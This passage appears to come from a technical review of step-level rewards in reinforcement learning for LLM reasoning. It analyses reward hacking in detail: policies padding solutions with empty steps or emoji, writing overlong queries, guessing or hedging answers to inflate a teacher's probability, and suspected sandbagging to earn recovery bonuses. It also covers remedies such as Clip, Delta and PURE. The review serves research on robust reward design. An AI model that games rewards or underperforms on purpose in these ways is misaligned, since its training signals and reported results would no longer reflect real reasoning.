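With a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters, this method scored 7.8 points higher than GRPO on AIME 2024. That difference combines the effects of the teacher's reward and the weights. The discrimination check would also suit step gains. Comparing the total gains of correct and wrong solutions to the same question would remove the differences in question difficulty that complicate the results of Yoon and colleagues and of Dou.

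### Padding with easy steps

The best-documented exploit involves rewarding step scores directly rather than changes in a potential. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model to estimate whether a solution was correct so far, using the kind of labels Math-Shepherd introduced. It then used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the sum of these step scores and an outcome reward.

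The policy learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing to the solution. In one printed solution to a question about a number sequence, early steps like "Understand pattern" and "Solve" score above 0.9. Later steps shrink to a single word or an emoji, but each still adds between 0.1 and 0.2 to the total, which reaches 146. In the paper's main set-up, a correct answer added only 5, less than six steps with scores of 0.9.

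For example, suppose a solution's steps score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the policy then repeats the last step ten times, with each repeat scoring 0.9.

| How the reward combines the scores | Original solution | With ten repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Sum of changes from one step to the next | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum after clipping at 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 |

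If the reward is the sum of the step scores, it grows with every repeated step. Averaging the scores doesn't fix this, because easy steps raise the average. Gao and colleagues added repetitions to existing solutions and found that dividing the reward by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty per step, could still favor the padded version. If each step is instead rewarded for the change in score, the rewards add up to the last score minus the first, and a step that leaves the score unchanged earns nothing. This protection holds as long as the algorithm uses the raw differences.

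Gao and colleagues tested two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold, 0.8 in the table, from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. An easy step then gets no reward, and a doubtful one gets a negative reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, the reverse of a step gain. The last step gets only the outcome reward. The differences still cancel, so the step rewards add up to the first score, here 0.6, however many steps follow.

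The next table shows accuracy on the MATH dataset, both when the model always writes its most probable token and when it samples.

| Reward | Most probable token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome plus summed scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Outcome plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Outcome plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Outcome plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

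Training on the summed scores damaged the model within one pass over the training data, while the other trained models had five passes. Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the decline. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but neither improved much on the outcome reward alone.

The paper's derivation implies that Delta also leaves a small incentive to pad. Delta credits each step with its own score plus the outcome reward, except the last step, which gets only the outcome reward. Adding another easy step therefore earns more credit than finishing, as long as the final answer stays correct. Adding Clip removes this incentive because it gives easy steps a score of zero. The combination had the highest accuracy under greedy decoding, but it led Delta by less than 1 point.

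Cheng, Qiao and colleagues proposed another remedy in *Stop Summation* (2025). Their method, PURE, credits a step with the lowest score from that point onwards instead of the sum of those scores. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so padding a solution doesn't increase the reward. But the reward also stays the same when a step improves without raising the lowest score. Raising the second score in the example from 0.7 to 0.8 would leave the minimum at 0.6.

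### Padding with step gains

Rewarding differences protects against padding only if later processing doesn't undo that protection. IG-Search divides the reward for each search by the length of the query. In a test, Liang and colleagues removed this division, so every token of a query received the full reward, and a 20-token query received four times as much in total as a 5-token query that found the same passages. The policy wrote abnormally long queries, and average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 40.8%.

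The rescaling in Dense-PACR could create a similar incentive. At each step number, the algorithm adds up each solution's discounted gains from that step onwards, then rescales the totals across the group so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. A solution that has already ended is given a total of zero before the rescaling.

Suppose seven of eight solutions end by step 12 and the eighth continues to step 20. If its remaining gains at step 15 add up to 0.01, it has the highest total in the group and gets the full reward of 1. If they add up to −0.01, it gets 0 rather than a penalty. The extra steps of an unusually long solution can therefore earn a large reward but are never penalized.

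This follows from the formula, but Yoon and colleagues did not observe such a failure. They also tested an alternative that compares each total with the average of the others and penalizes steps that fall below it. With this alternative, the policy learned faster at first but leveled off at a lower accuracy. They attribute the lower accuracy to the penalties narrowing the policy's exploration too early.

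Some log gains are extreme, so limiting them is useful, but too tight a limit may hurt training. IG-Search compresses gains above 3, and removing this step lowered its accuracy by 1.0 point. In early experiments with CIGPO, Dou clipped the gains at ±0.5 and rescaled them together with the final reward. The gains then hardly varied, and only 2% of the outputs were correct. Dou didn't test whether the clipping or the joint rescaling caused the failure.

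### Setbacks and recoveries

Ai and colleagues suspect that MRT encourages sandbagging, in which a policy lowers the potential on purpose to earn a bonus for recovering. To test this, they tracked how often the potential fell from one segment to the next while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rate was similar under MRT and SHAPE at first. Later it declined steadily under SHAPE but spiked several times under MRT.

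More frequent falls could come from sandbagging, but also from unstable training or a policy that tries more approaches. If Ai and colleagues estimated these potentials from eight completions, as they did in training, many of the recorded falls would be due to noise. When the true potential stays at 0.5, the second of two such estimates has a 40% chance of being lower than the first. At a true potential of 0.95, the chance is 24%. The recorded rate of falls can therefore change just because more steps in the policy's solutions have high or middling potentials.

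If the model is sandbagging, the potential should fall and then recover, and the solution should end correctly. A stronger test would count such sequences and check whether they become more common during training than falls without a recovery. The plot shows only falls, so it can't distinguish these cases. It does show that MRT's bonus didn't train the policy to make steady progress, which is consistent with the bonus ignoring the potential at the end of the segment it rewards.

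### Raising the probability without better reasoning

A policy might also raise the teacher's probability of the correct answer by stating the answer before working it out. Whether this increases the expected reward depends on the reward's scale. Suppose the teacher initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, which changes to 0.99 after a correct guess and 0.01 after a wrong one.

| Chance that the guess is right | Average plain gain | Average log gain |
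|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.00 | −2.02 |
| 60% | +0.30 | −0.64 |
| 90% | +0.59 | +0.73 |

With plain probabilities, guessing has a positive expected reward when the policy guesses right more often than the teacher's initial probability of the correct answer. This could happen after several passes over the same training questions, when the policy has memorized some of the answers. A correct guess then gets almost the whole gain, and any sound reasoning after it gets no reward. The log gain penalizes wrong guesses so heavily that guesses must be right about 74% of the time to have a positive expected reward.

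The log gain has the opposite weakness: it rewards hedging. If the teacher initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, a list of ten candidates that includes it might raise this to 0.1. The log gain would be 4.6, but the plain gain only 0.099. Even if half of such lists left out the correct answer and cut its probability to 0.0001, the log gain would still average 1.15. This example is a calculation, not an observed exploit, but it fits with what Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect, that log rewards lead a model to spread its probability over all plausible answers.

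A large enough outcome reward limits both strategies, since the policy earns it only by giving a single correct answer at the end. It doesn't discourage lucky guesses or memorized answers, because those earn it too.

The design of the teacher's context can remove the incentive more directly. In IG-Search, the real and the random contexts both contain the policy's reasoning and its query. A guess in either one raises both probabilities, so most of its effect cancels. The two contexts differ only in the passages and the policy's summary of them. A guess could still enter through the summary, but Liang and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy (42.8% against 43.0%) when they kept the original summary in both contexts.

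CIGPO's reward, as Dou defines it, depends only on the question and the documents the agent has read, so a guess in the reasoning doesn't affect it. TIPS and IGPO include the policy's own text, so the policy can exploit them by writing a guess. CIGPO's approach doesn't work for mathematical reasoning, where the reward has to evaluate the policy's text.

Yoon and colleagues' comparison of coherent and flawed solutions is the closest of these tests to a check for shortcuts. Flawed solutions had a smaller share of steps with a positive gain, so the reward favors sound reasoning to some extent. But the solutions came from existing models that had not been trained on this reward. The link between this share and sound reasoning could weaken once a policy learns to maximize the share directly.

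A policy can raise its Sparse-PACR bonus without changing its reasoning, because PACR starts a new step at each line break or full stop. Suppose a solution has ten steps, six of them with a positive gain, and its total gain is positive. Sparse-PACR gives it a bonus of 0.6. If the same text were written as one long sentence, it would count as a single positive step and get a bonus of 1.0. Sparse-PACR therefore rewards long, unbroken sentences, which are harder to read. Dense-PACR is less sensitive to how the text is divided because splitting a step doesn't change the sum of its gains.

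### Diversity and readability

Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled solutions is correct, gives a partial indication of whether step rewards make a policy's solutions more alike, since a policy that always tries the same approach gains little from extra attempts. Gao and colleagues measured it on MATH for six Qwen models, with and without the combination of Clip and Delta. The step reward raised the accuracy of a single sampled solution by 0.4 to 1.8 points for every model, while the change in pass@16 ranged from −0.2 to +0.4 points.

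The step reward thus made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but hardly extended the range of problems they could solve. Setlur and colleagues found a much larger benefit, more than 7 points, with step gains. This could be because the reward used by Gao and colleagues, after clipping, mostly penalizes doubtful steps, whereas a gain from a complementary teacher can reinforce a promising step that the policy rarely turns into a correct solution. The models and training set-ups also differed, so the comparison isn't a direct test. Pass@16 is also only a rough measure of diversity, because it can rise when the same approach succeeds more often.

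The clearest evidence on readability is that padding harms it, since a solution that ends in single words and emoji is useless to a reader. This doesn't show whether a well-behaved step reward makes reasoning clearer. Yoon and colleagues used a suitable method in their first tests, where GPT-5 sorted solutions by coherence, but they applied it to existing models and evaluated the models they trained by accuracy. The same judge could compare correct solutions to the same questions from a policy trained with step gains and one trained only on outcomes, which would show whether the reward improves the reasoning or only the answers.
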